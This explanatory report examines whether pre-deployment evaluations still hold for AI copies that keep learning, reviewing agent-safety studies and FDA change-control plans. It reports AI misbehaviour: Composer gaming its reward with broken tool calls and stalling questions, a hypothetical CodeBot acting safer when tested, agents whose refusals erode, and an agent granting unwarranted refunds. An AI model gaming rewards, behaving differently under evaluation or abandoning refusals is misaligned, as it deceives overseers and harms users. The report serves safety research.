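# Does a Pre-Deployment Evaluation Still Hold for Copies of an AI That Keep Learning?

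## What a pre-deployment evaluation tests, and how copies that keep learning come to differ

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that the developer of an AI system or an outside body, such as a government's AI safety institute, runs on the system before its release. The results help the developer decide whether to release the system and with what safeguards. Afterwards, they serve as a public account of what the system can do and how it tends to behave.

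Many of the systems that go through such tests run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in and produce text. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and in most products the weights then stay fixed. Researchers and companies are now working on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release without a separate training phase. Such a system comes to differ from the version that evaluators tested. If thousands of copies each learn in a different place, they also come to differ from one another.

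### The tests and their two assumptions

Evaluators test a snapshot, the exact state of the system at one moment. The position paper *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) lists the usual methods. The simplest are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Other tests use long conversations, or give the system tools and a task. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to elicit behaviour that the developer meant to prevent. In similar tests for dangerous capabilities, experts ask for help with, say, a biological weapon in increasingly sophisticated ways, and record how much useful information they get. Evaluators also test altered versions of the snapshot, such as one without training in harmlessness, which gives some idea of what a user could get out of the system by tampering with it. The developer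 then publishes the findings in a model card, which Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), describes as a nutrition label for models.

None of these tests is a conversation with a real user, so evaluators rely on two assumptions to apply the results to real use. Pacchiardi and colleagues call them temporal invariance and user invariance. Temporal invariance means that the system stays the same over time, so a result from March still holds in September. User invariance means that the system is the same for every user, so a result from one running copy holds for all of them. In both cases, "the same" means that a given input leads to the same probabilities over possible outputs. The answers themselves can still vary, since language models choose their words partly at random.

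The safeguards that run after release depend on these assumptions too. Developers calibrate filters and other monitors on the snapshot, so if the system has changed since, a monitor may raise false alarms or miss a kind of failure that the snapshot never showed.

Suppose an assistant passes its evaluation and 10,000 employers each install a copy, including a hospital's billing office, a primary school, and a firm that tests other companies' computer security. A copy here is a running instance with its own memory and, if it learns that way, its own weights. On the first morning both assumptions hold, and one evaluation covers all 10,000 copies. Chan puts forward much larger scenarios for discussion, including one in which half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

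### How two copies come to give different answers

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by what experience changes in them.

| Level | What experience changes | How long the change lasts | In one of the workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | Every question arrives as if it were the first |
| In-context | The text of the current session, which the model reads before each answer | Until the session ends | A clerk corrects a form once, and the copy gets it right for the rest of the conversation |
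| Storage-based | Notes or files outside the model | Across sessions | The copy writes the correction down and reads it again next week |
| Weight-based | The weights | Across sessions | The correction alters the network itself |

One system can combine several levels. Storage-based and weight-based learning can happen separately for each user, which breaks both assumptions, or centrally in a single model that everybody shares, which breaks only the first.

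The paper puts this into a short notation. At any moment a system has a state *z*, which holds everything that carries over from the past: earlier messages, memories, weights. When an input *x* arrives, the system draws its output *y* from a probability distribution written *p*(· | *z*, *x*), which reads "the probabilities of all possible outputs, given this state and this input". The world then responds with some feedback *r*, and the state changes. With a counter *n* for the steps and the letter *U* for the update rule:

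*z*ₙ₊₁ = *U*(*z*ₙ, *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *r*ₙ)

In a frozen system, the state *z* stays at its starting value *z*₀, so the output depends only on the input and the evaluation result still applies after deployment. In a learning system, two copies start at *z*₀ but receive different inputs and feedback, so they reach different states. They then draw their answers to the same question *x* from different distributions.

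Suppose that at release the assistant refuses 95 times out of 100 when asked to write a program that tries common passwords against a login page. After three months, the copy at the security firm has notes recording that the staff test such pages with their clients' permission, and it now writes the program 80 times out of 100. The copy at the primary school still refuses 95 times, so the evaluator's figure is accurate for that copy but no longer for the firm's. The firm's copy may well be behaving properly, since its users do have permission, so divergence isn't a fault in itself. But nobody can tell from the original report which copies the figure still fits.

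A copy's outputs also affect what it learns from next, because users react to them and because a copy with tools partly chooses what it sees. If the security firm's staff find their copy obliging, they will bring it more requests of the same kind, and it will learn from those too.

### How an evaluation expires

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argues in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) that the evaluation of a continually learning system has something like a half-life. Developers today train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. Because the weights are frozen, people use the same model that was tested, and when the developer trains a new version, somebody evaluates again. A continually learning system keeps changing after its evaluation, so the system people use can come to differ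 from the one that was tested.

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. It passes its pre-release evaluation because testers find that it refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot changes over the next six months even though nobody attacks it. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users, most of them honest, push back when it refuses a request, and it refuses less often because the learning favours whatever satisfies users. CodeBot may also start to answer more cautiously when a question has the formal, systematic style of a test, in which case a new evaluation would measure only how it behaves under evaluation.

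The argument makes two claims that need different support. The first is that the evaluation report describes an earlier version of the model. This is true by definition once the weights have changed, but it shows little on its own, because a network can change in many places and still answer every test question as before. The second, more important claim is that ordinary use pushes behaviour in a bad direction, and an imaginary product can't show how often or how fast that happens. Barez expects it to happen because a model's refusals are stored in the same weights that the learning alters, with no barrier around them. Chan cites a supporting finding that fine-tuning, or further training, on harmless and widely used data can weaken a model's safety training.

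Evaluating again is the obvious remedy, but it has two problems. Barez and Chan both warn that a system that learns from everything will also learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. This seems avoidable, because a tester can switch learning off during the test, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for their own experiments, or test a duplicate and then delete it. Cost is the harder problem. Re-testing each of the 10,000 assistants once a week would mean 520,000 evaluations a year, and Chan considers current methods too expensive to run continually.

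### Learning in released products

By March 2026 a commercial coding model was already doing something close to what CodeBot does, though in January Barez had thought continual learning at scale was still far off for the leading models. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its model Composer by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a reward signal favours some outputs over others. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. It turns the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a suite of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

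In a comparison on live traffic, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, which explains the appeal of this training. But the model also learned behaviours that nobody had chosen. The training at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. At another point it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. This is the opposite of CodeBot's eroding refusals, since Composer came to do too little, but the mechanism is the one Barez described, in which the model's behaviour follows a slightly wrong signal from users.

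Composer is still easier to oversee than CodeBot because its updates are made centrally and every checkpoint is tested before anyone uses it. The model stays the same for a few hours at a time (temporal invariance), and all users get more or less the same model at any given moment (user invariance). Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would end user invariance too.

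Most products don't keep learning in this way. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from late October 2026, still describes language models as largely static once deployed, and proposes a research method for building new facts into them. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

Storage-based learning has reached the mass market. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that OpenAI began in June to roll out a new ChatGPT memory system called "Dreaming", which combines what a user has said across conversations and revises its memories over time. Paying subscribers in the United States got it first, with free users to follow. So the ordinary assistant of December 2026 learns within a session and often through stored memories, while its weights stay fixed between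 versions. Giving each copy its own weights is mostly confined to research.

### Whether memory counts, and whether anyone can read it

Barez leaves stored memories out of the argument that evaluations expire. If a system retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete it, but nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A later paper by Pacchiardi, Barez and colleagues counts memory as continual learning.

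The wider definition is the right one for judging whether a test result still applies. A result stops applying when *p*(· | *z*, *x*) changes, and a page of notes can change it as surely as new weights can. Notes alone changed it for the copy at the security firm. Barez's contrast is useful when it comes to repair, where it matters how the learning is stored, but deletion is less simple than it sounds. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026), deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not erase the memories the system derived from it.

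*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on language-model agents, draws two more useful distinctions. Updates are bounded if something limits how far the system can drift from the checkpoint that evaluators tested, and unbounded otherwise. They are legible if a person can inspect them to find out what the system has learned, and opaque otherwise. Both distinctions are matters of degree. Text notes tend to be more bounded and legible than weight changes, but researchers may be able to interpret some weight changes, and a hundred thousand pages of notes are legible only in principle.

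If a copy's updates are bounded and readable, an overseer can search its notes for a worrying new aim and remove them when the copy has changed too much. But testing still gets harder. After months of work, a copy's memory holds long chains of events, each following from the last, and testers will struggle to fabricate such a history before release. They can build a synthetic memory anyway or test real checkpoints at intervals, but both cost money. They can also test with no memory and hope that the results carry over. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic that they will, but only for text-based learning within tight enough bounds.

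One drawback of text is that it is easy to pass on. If the 10,000 assistants write to a shared memory, they will diverge less, but a bad lesson from one office can spread to all the others.

### A system with no finished version

So far there has always been a released version from which to measure drift. That starting point would mean much less for brain-like AGI, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes studies. This is an artificial general intelligence that would learn and think on the same principles as the human brain. People keep learning by the same process throughout life, rather than training for some years and then running on fixed settings. A brain-like system that came across two seemingly contradictory facts would likewise make lasting changes to its understanding, whether it was in the developer's laboratory or a customer's office. Evaluators could test it at any time,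 but the result would describe the system only as it was on the day of the test.

Byrnes has considered keeping an early snapshot of the system running, with a veto over what the later system does. He thinks the idea is reasonable but has obvious flaws. The later system might learn to fool the snapshot, or it might have changed for the better, and the snapshot would then hold it back.

Readable notes may be safer than continued changes to a model's weights, but Byrnes argues that they are not enough in the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a post from March 2026. Byrnes's example is a language model whose training data contain nothing about linear algebra and which is given the textbooks to read before it answers. Byrnes predicts that it could not build on them. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding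 matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of processing steps to work all this out each time it produces a piece of text. Its own notes don't help, because if its weights don't change, the notes are only more text to work through, like the textbooks. A human student can learn the subject in weeks or months because the student's brain keeps changing.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that a model can write an explanation suited to itself, read it back and build on it, so the limit on steps within a single pass needn't limit the whole process. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as the whole of linear algebra. Nobody had run the experiment at the time.

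If notes are enough for learning on the job, developers can keep the changes in capable assistants bounded and readable. If learning deeply on the job requires new weights, the most capable systems will also be the ones that come to differ most from the versions that were tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might then keep such systems mostly in-house and release tested snapshots, although competition from open-source developers could push them to release the learning systems themselves.

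### What a certificate could cover

Suppose that some months after release, each of the 10,000 assistants still has the certificate from its evaluation. How far we can rely on that certificate depends on what it certifies.

A pre-deployment evaluation may certify the snapshot, meaning the distribution *p*(· | *z*₀, *x*), which is what evaluators test now. That certificate never becomes false, but it applies to fewer and fewer copies as they keep learning.

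An evaluation may instead certify that the learning process, which starts from *z*₀ and follows the update rule *U*, will not lead to an unacceptable state under the experiences that workplaces are likely to supply. That would cover copies nobody has examined. Evaluators would have to watch the system learn, for instance in simulated workplaces, which is much more work than testing it once.

An evaluation may instead certify limits on what any copy may do, whatever its state. A copy without access to the payment system can't make payments, as long as learning can't change its permissions. Limits on behaviour are less reliable because a filter has to recognise what it is supposed to stop, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may develop abilities and tendencies that output filters miss or catch too late. Barez suggests limiting the drift itself by requiring each system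 to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and automatically starting a new evaluation when it strays too far. Nobody has yet fully worked out how to measure that distance.

Whatever the certificate covers, somebody has to check that it still holds for the current copies. Sampling means testing some of the 10,000 copies and drawing conclusions about the rest. Periodic re-testing means evaluating a copy again at set intervals, so that no result gets too old. Rollback means replacing a changed copy with an earlier checkpoint, preferably one that has passed an evaluation. This erases whatever the copy has learned since that checkpoint.

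## Language-model agents whose safety was measured as they learned

The most direct way to check whether a system still passes a safety test after further learning is to repeat the test as it learns. Since 2025, several research groups have done this with agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. In most of the experiments, the agents became less safe, even when they had learned only from harmless work. In others, safety held steady or improved. The difference may depend partly on what an agent keeps from its experience.

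### Learning from harmless tasks only

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. The models' weights never changed. After each task the agent wrote a few short lessons, and on later tasks the software added the three most relevant ones to the prompt.

The agents learned by doing 106 web tasks on a replica of a Reddit-style forum and 269 chores in a virtual household, none of them harmful. Every 10 steps on the web and every 20 in the household, the researchers gave the agents a separate set of harmful requests and recorded the percentage they carried out. The table shows these percentages for five of the models.

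| Model | Web, before learning | Web, after | Household, before learning | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 21.2 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 30.1 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 24.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 25.3 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 15.6 | 24.5 |

The rates rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. In a separate experiment, the researchers built the memory in advance and froze it. The rate then rose for all seven models on each of three tests.

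One longer run used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and went past 800 steps. On Agent-SafetyBench, a broader test with 657 web cases, the share of unsafe outcomes rose from about 52% to just over 55% and remained higher. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as continued erosion of safety. The increase is also small for so much learning, since the same model had already reached 54.2% with a frozen memory built from 812 tasks.

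The change in any single model could be partly chance. The web test in the table has 100 requests, so Claude's rise amounts to five more requests, and the paper mentions no repeat runs. The finding is convincing because it recurs across models and tests. It is less clear how well it applies to the systems of late 2026, because the newest models in the study date from 2025.

### How a harmless memory weakens a refusal

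One of the household cases shows how this happens:

1. The agent completes harmless chores and writes down what worked. One of its lessons is to start by finding and activating key components, such as lighting.
2. A new request arrives: turn on the candle and put it in the cabinet. This would be a fire hazard, so the agent ought to refuse.
3. The software looks for relevant lessons. It finds three, about activating components, locating objects and breaking a task into smaller steps.
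4. All three are about getting things done. Nothing in the memory is about when to stop, because the harmless chores never gave the agent a reason to refuse.
5. The model reads the lessons just before the request, explains how each of them applies, and plans to pick up the candle, light it and put it in the cabinet.

A longer prompt can also confuse a model, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the lessons and padded the general instructions to the same average length. On web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out stayed within three points of its starting level for all five models, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. On household tasks, the padding moved the rate by up to 3.3 points in either direction, so Qwen3-235B's rise of 2.6 points there is no larger than a change of wording can produce.

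The control also doesn't rule out that some of the effect comes from an instruction rather than from the lessons. In the household prompts that the paper prints, the lessons come with an instruction to discuss each of them "and then take action", which the padded version lacks.

GPT-4o also behaved unsafely more often on the web cases when the software retrieved more lessons at a time, and a Qwen3 model did worse in the household with seven or nine lessons than with one or three.

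Three annotators then reviewed the cases in which adding memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these to lessons about how to carry out a task, but some had a different cause. In the household setting, between 18% and 39% of the cases, depending on the model, arose because the memories had taught the agent to format its plan correctly. Before that, the agent had failed at the harmful task because it lacked the skill. These cases still matter because the harm is the same, but they don't show that the agent became less likely to refuse. An evaluator who sees a low rate of harmful actions before release needs to know how much of it comes from refusal and how much from incompetence, because an agent that learns will become more competent.

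### Storing refusals as well

Real agents will also receive harmful requests, and their memory can then include refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested this case by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience. In one version the added experience contained only refusals, in another only successful executions, and in a third a mixture of both.

With execution memories alone, the agents carried out more and more harmful requests. Refusal memories largely prevented this rise, even when mixed with execution memories, but agents that had them refused or failed noticeably more harmless tasks. In the household setting, agents with the mixture were safer than those with only execution memories and more useful than those with only refusals. The researchers chose the memories by hand, whereas a deployed copy would have to recognise a harmful request correctly before it could store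 the right lesson from it.

### A sudden change and a gradual one

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-directed learning that goes wrong in unintended ways. Their largest drop in refusals came from a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The agent worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because about a quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor successes.

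Changing the prompt recovered some of the loss. When the prompt described the memories as reference material and told the model to decide for itself, refusals went back up to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%.

Another of their agents handled customer service. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversation and put ten test questions to the agent after every ten rounds. Its safety remained stable through round 50, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, in the preceding ten rounds the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Ten questions make a coarse test, but the case matters for anyone who plans to re-test at intervals, because the round 50 result was correct and yet no longer described the agent within ten rounds.

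Shao and colleagues also studied weight-based learning. They had two models with 7 billion parameters set themselves coding problems and train on their attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten, the share of safe answers gradually fell, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one such model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. The models were small and had not been trained as assistants, so training could remove fewer refusals than it could from a released product. But the decline was starker in a computer-use agent that trained on its own failures. Before training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, and afterwards it did neither.

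### Experiments in which safety held or improved

Harmless work can also make an agent safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had seven open models complete 0 to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a bank balance or reading emails, and then gave them one of 400 harmful requests in the same session. All seven handled the requests more safely after 20 tasks than at the start. The smallest Llama model went from 6% safe to 58%, and the largest Gemma model went from 83% to 92%. Results varied by no more than about two points across three runs with different random seeds.

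The improvement carried over to two existing safety tests, with average gains of 8 points on Agent-SafetyBench and 23 on the other, and the agents remained about as good at ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues had found that harmless experience made agents less safe on Agent-SafetyBench. The two groups used different judges and different parts of the test, but these differences are unlikely to explain why their results went in opposite directions.

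A more likely reason is the form in which the model receives the experience. Sun and colleagues kept the whole session history in the model's context and replaced parts of it to see which ones affected safety. When they swapped the agent's earlier answers for unrelated text, safety still improved. Compared with an empty conversation of the same structure, adding only the users' requests raised safety by 17 points on average, while adding only the agent's answers raised it by 8. So most of the benefit came from seeing a series of ordinary requests. A memory of distilled lessons discards those requests and keeps instructions for completing tasks. This explanation is a guess, since neither group tested the other's kind of memory, but it would be easy to check.

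The gain is also temporary, because it depends on the history of one session and disappears when that history is cleared. Still, it shows that an evaluation can underestimate an agent's safety. Most safety tests for agents give the harmful request before any other work, so a copy that has already done other tasks in its session may be safer than it was when tested.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at whether bad memories get worse by themselves. They gave nine models a memory that already contained misleading entries, such as a claim that a risky remedy had worked well. The models then answered three rounds of related questions, and the software stored each answer for use in the next round.

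On the 108 question-and-answer cases, the nine models gave unsafe advice an average of 76% of the time in the first round and 75% in the third, so storing their own answers for three rounds did not make them worse. The planted entries had already raised the rate in the first round. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave unsafe advice in 67% of first-round cases with the memory and 27% without it.

In another version with biased feedback, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice, and the average rose from 76% to 86% over the same three rounds. Cursor had a milder version of this problem when Composer learned from a slightly wrong reward. Xie and colleagues had more success with tools that let the model check facts on the web and correct its own memory, which brought the third-round average down to 35% when there was no biased feedback. The tools also helped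 when feedback was biased, but less.

### Narrow training with broad effects

When learning does change the weights, it can alter behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models further on code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained on matched control data did not give such answers. If this happened in deployment, a copy that picked up bad habits in one job could change in areas nobody would think to retest.

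OpenAI has described a similar but harmless problem, in which training one "Nerdy" personality led to talk of goblins that spread beyond that personality.

Later work has found that emergent misalignment is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tried to produce it in 12 open models and trained nearly all of them twice, with different random seeds. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Both are very large, so the result is less reassuring for companies that deploy large models, although a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI was unaffected. Three other models became misaligned in only one run, and the remaining seven showed no clear effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models that found rates well below 1%.

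*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment drops significantly when the format changes from requests for advice to coding, or the other way round. The damage may therefore stay closer to the training data than the first reports suggested, but a test in the wrong format could miss it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar problem with corrective training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Forty sound examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model no longer resisted. A developer who corrects a drifting copy with a little extra training could be misled in the same way, and would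 have to test whether the correction lasts once the copy resumes learning.

Examples in a prompt can have a comparable effect without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), eight examples of bad financial or sports advice led to misaligned answers to 32% to 34% of unrelated questions when the prompt presented them as demonstrations of how to answer, but to about 1% when it presented the same text as documents. This fits the partial success Shao and colleagues had when they told their agent to treat memories as reference material. Developers of storage-based systems can therefore test whether a stored note reaches the model as a record or as an example to follow.

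All of these studies of emergent misalignment used deliberately bad material. They show how far a change can spread once it has begun, but not how often ordinary work would start one.

### Whether identical copies drift alike

Most of the experiments so far follow one agent through one history or average over different models. An operator with 10,000 copies of one model also needs to know how much the copies differ. Suppose that every copy carries out 20% of harmful requests at release, and that the average a year later is 30%. Every copy might now be at 30%, or seven in eight might still be at 20% while the eighth carries out all of them. In the second case, a check of five random copies would miss the fully compliant ones about half the time.

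Identical copies of an agent can behave differently on the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the same Qwen3 model on the same programming task, with deliberate randomness switched off. The outputs matched for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly. That difference led to different first actions, and eventually one run solved the task while the other failed. These agents weren't learning, but if they had been, one would have stored a lesson from a success and the other from a failure.

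For weight-based learning, the repeated runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* come closest to a comparison of copies, since they used the same model and data each time. Of the 11 models with two runs, three gave a clear result in only one. Two runs per model are too few to estimate how much the results vary. Most work on the subject includes even less repetition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of models and training conditions, but its uncertainty estimates leave out the variation between training runs because repeating them all would have taken too much computing power.

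Only one of the studies here was designed around copies that start out identical. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, created groups of eight copies of one model that differed only in a short private briefing. The copies discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds, and filled in a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget before and after the discussion. Their answers shifted slightly more, by about 0.18 points per trait, than those of copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. Copies that worked alone for the 30 rounds also shifted, by about three quarters as much, so agents can drift without interacting with other agents.

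Zheng and colleagues also found that in one budget scenario, the variance between groups was about half as large after discussion as without it, while in the other it was about four times as large. These figures rest on eight groups with discussion and five without, too few to measure a variance well. A personality questionnaire is also not a safety test, and none of the studies described here measured how much identical copies come to differ in safety as each one learns.

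*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had agents learn simulated trading tasks and checked whether later, unrelated lessons damaged a skill they had already learned. The losses were concentrated in a minority of the learning histories. The study tested skill, so it gives only a hint of how safety might vary across copies. If safety behaves the same way, most copies will stay close to their evaluation result and a few will move far from it.

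Better evidence would come from giving many copies of one model their own streams of work and running the same safety test on all of them at intervals. Few studies do this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, found little evidence about what happens when a system keeps learning after a problem has been dealt with. Even the refund case followed only one copy of the customer-service agent, so nobody knows whether a second copy would also have collapsed at round 60, at some other round, or not at all.

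## Medical software that changes after approval: the FDA's change control plans

Regulators of medical devices have faced a version of this problem since at least 2019. Software that reads medical scans can improve by learning from patients at the hospital that uses it, but it is then no longer the version the regulator reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device, describing which changes they intend to make later and how they will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

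### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan may get a different reading in June than in January. The algorithm first learns, for instance from new cases in its training data, and then an update puts the new version into use. The manufacturer has a chance to test the new version before that update.

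The AI products that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked, and any significant change was likely to need a new submission, even if it improved the software, such as retraining that helped it find more tumours. Carvalho (2025) reports in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplementary applications for the 1,678 devices of all kinds that the FDA had approved through its most demanding route by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* points out that such rules are a minor problem for a model that its maker retrains occasionally but a major one for a model that learns in real time.

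Keeping the software locked also has drawbacks. Carvalho notes that a locked device often performs worse on cases unlike those in its training data, while the new data that could correct this go unused.

The FDA said in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to carry out its proposal fully. Congress provided them in December 2022 with section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets manufacturers change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section applies to every type of device. The agency published guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers are not required to have a plan.

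### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on new data from the same kind of patients, to accept images from another make of scanner, or to improve results for a group of patients on whom it had too little data at first. No change may take the device outside its intended use. The FDA also advises against most changes to the diseases and patients that the device is for, because the agency would struggle to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe.

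The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change, from collecting data and retraining the model to evaluating and releasing the new version. Developers must not have access to the test cases while they work on the model, since a model can score well on cases it has already learned. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. It compares the new version with both the original and the previous version, which helps catch a slow decline over several updates. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

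In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, retraining a model to raise fewer alarms and accepting images from a cheaper camera might each be harmless, but together they might cause the model to miss more cases.

### When a change falls inside the plan

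Before each update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it followed the protocol in making and testing it. If so, it documents the change in its own records and releases the update without FDA review. If the manufacturer later applies to the FDA for something else, it has to summarise these changes, but the FDA doesn't intend to reassess them.

If the plan doesn't list a change, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change will probably need a new submission. Most listed changes will probably need one too if the manufacturer doesn't make and test them as the plan describes. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

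The guidance illustrates this with invented devices, four of which appear here:

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and the monitor still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original | The retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this |
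| Skin-lesion software | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | It uses images from a heat-sensing camera |
| Feeding-tube software | Retraining helps it find more misplaced tubes on chest X-rays | It also looks for collapsed lungs |
| Ventilator software | Retraining improves the recommended settings for one group of patients | The same retraining, but the manufacturer had to use a different standard for the correct answers |

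The intensive-care monitor example most closely resembles the problems of AI evaluation. Retraining gives the monitor an ability that nobody planned and the protocol has no way to measure. The manufacturer notices the ability and wants to sell it, so it goes back to the FDA. A less attentive manufacturer could release the same model as a routine update.

In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff worked through another of the examples (*Final Guidance*, 2025). A manufacturer sells an imaging system together with an imaging drug, and the system's software highlights spots that may be cancerous. The plan allows retraining to speed up detection, provided that sensitivity (the share of real lesions the software highlights) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves alone) don't fall below set levels. After retraining, the software processes images 20% faster and its accuracy is statistically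 equivalent to the original's, so the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer would have to apply again to use the software with a different dose of the drug.

The example has no accuracy figures, so suppose the plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90%. In the test, the retrained software finds 368 of 400 lesions, which is 92%. But 400 lesions are only a sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 95%, so the true sensitivity could be below the minimum. If the software had found 920 of 1,000 lesions, also 92%, the interval would run from just over 90% to just under 94%, and the software would pass. The protocol therefore has to fix both the pass mark and the statistical test in advance.

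At least one manufacturer has updated a product in this way. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without surgery. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. But Fibresolve is a locked device, so the plan only gave its manufacturer a quicker way to move from one fixed version to the next.

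### Updates that software makes by itself

Copies that keep learning would need a plan that covers automatic updates, which the FDA is willing to consider. A manufacturer has to state whether people or software will put each change into effect. An update is automatic if no step needs human input or review, and the FDA also calls this "continuous learning" in the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). The FDA regards plans with automatic updates as more complex and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency first. It also suggests that the plan set boundaries on the range of automatic updates. The software does not retrain itself in any of the guidance's six worked examples.

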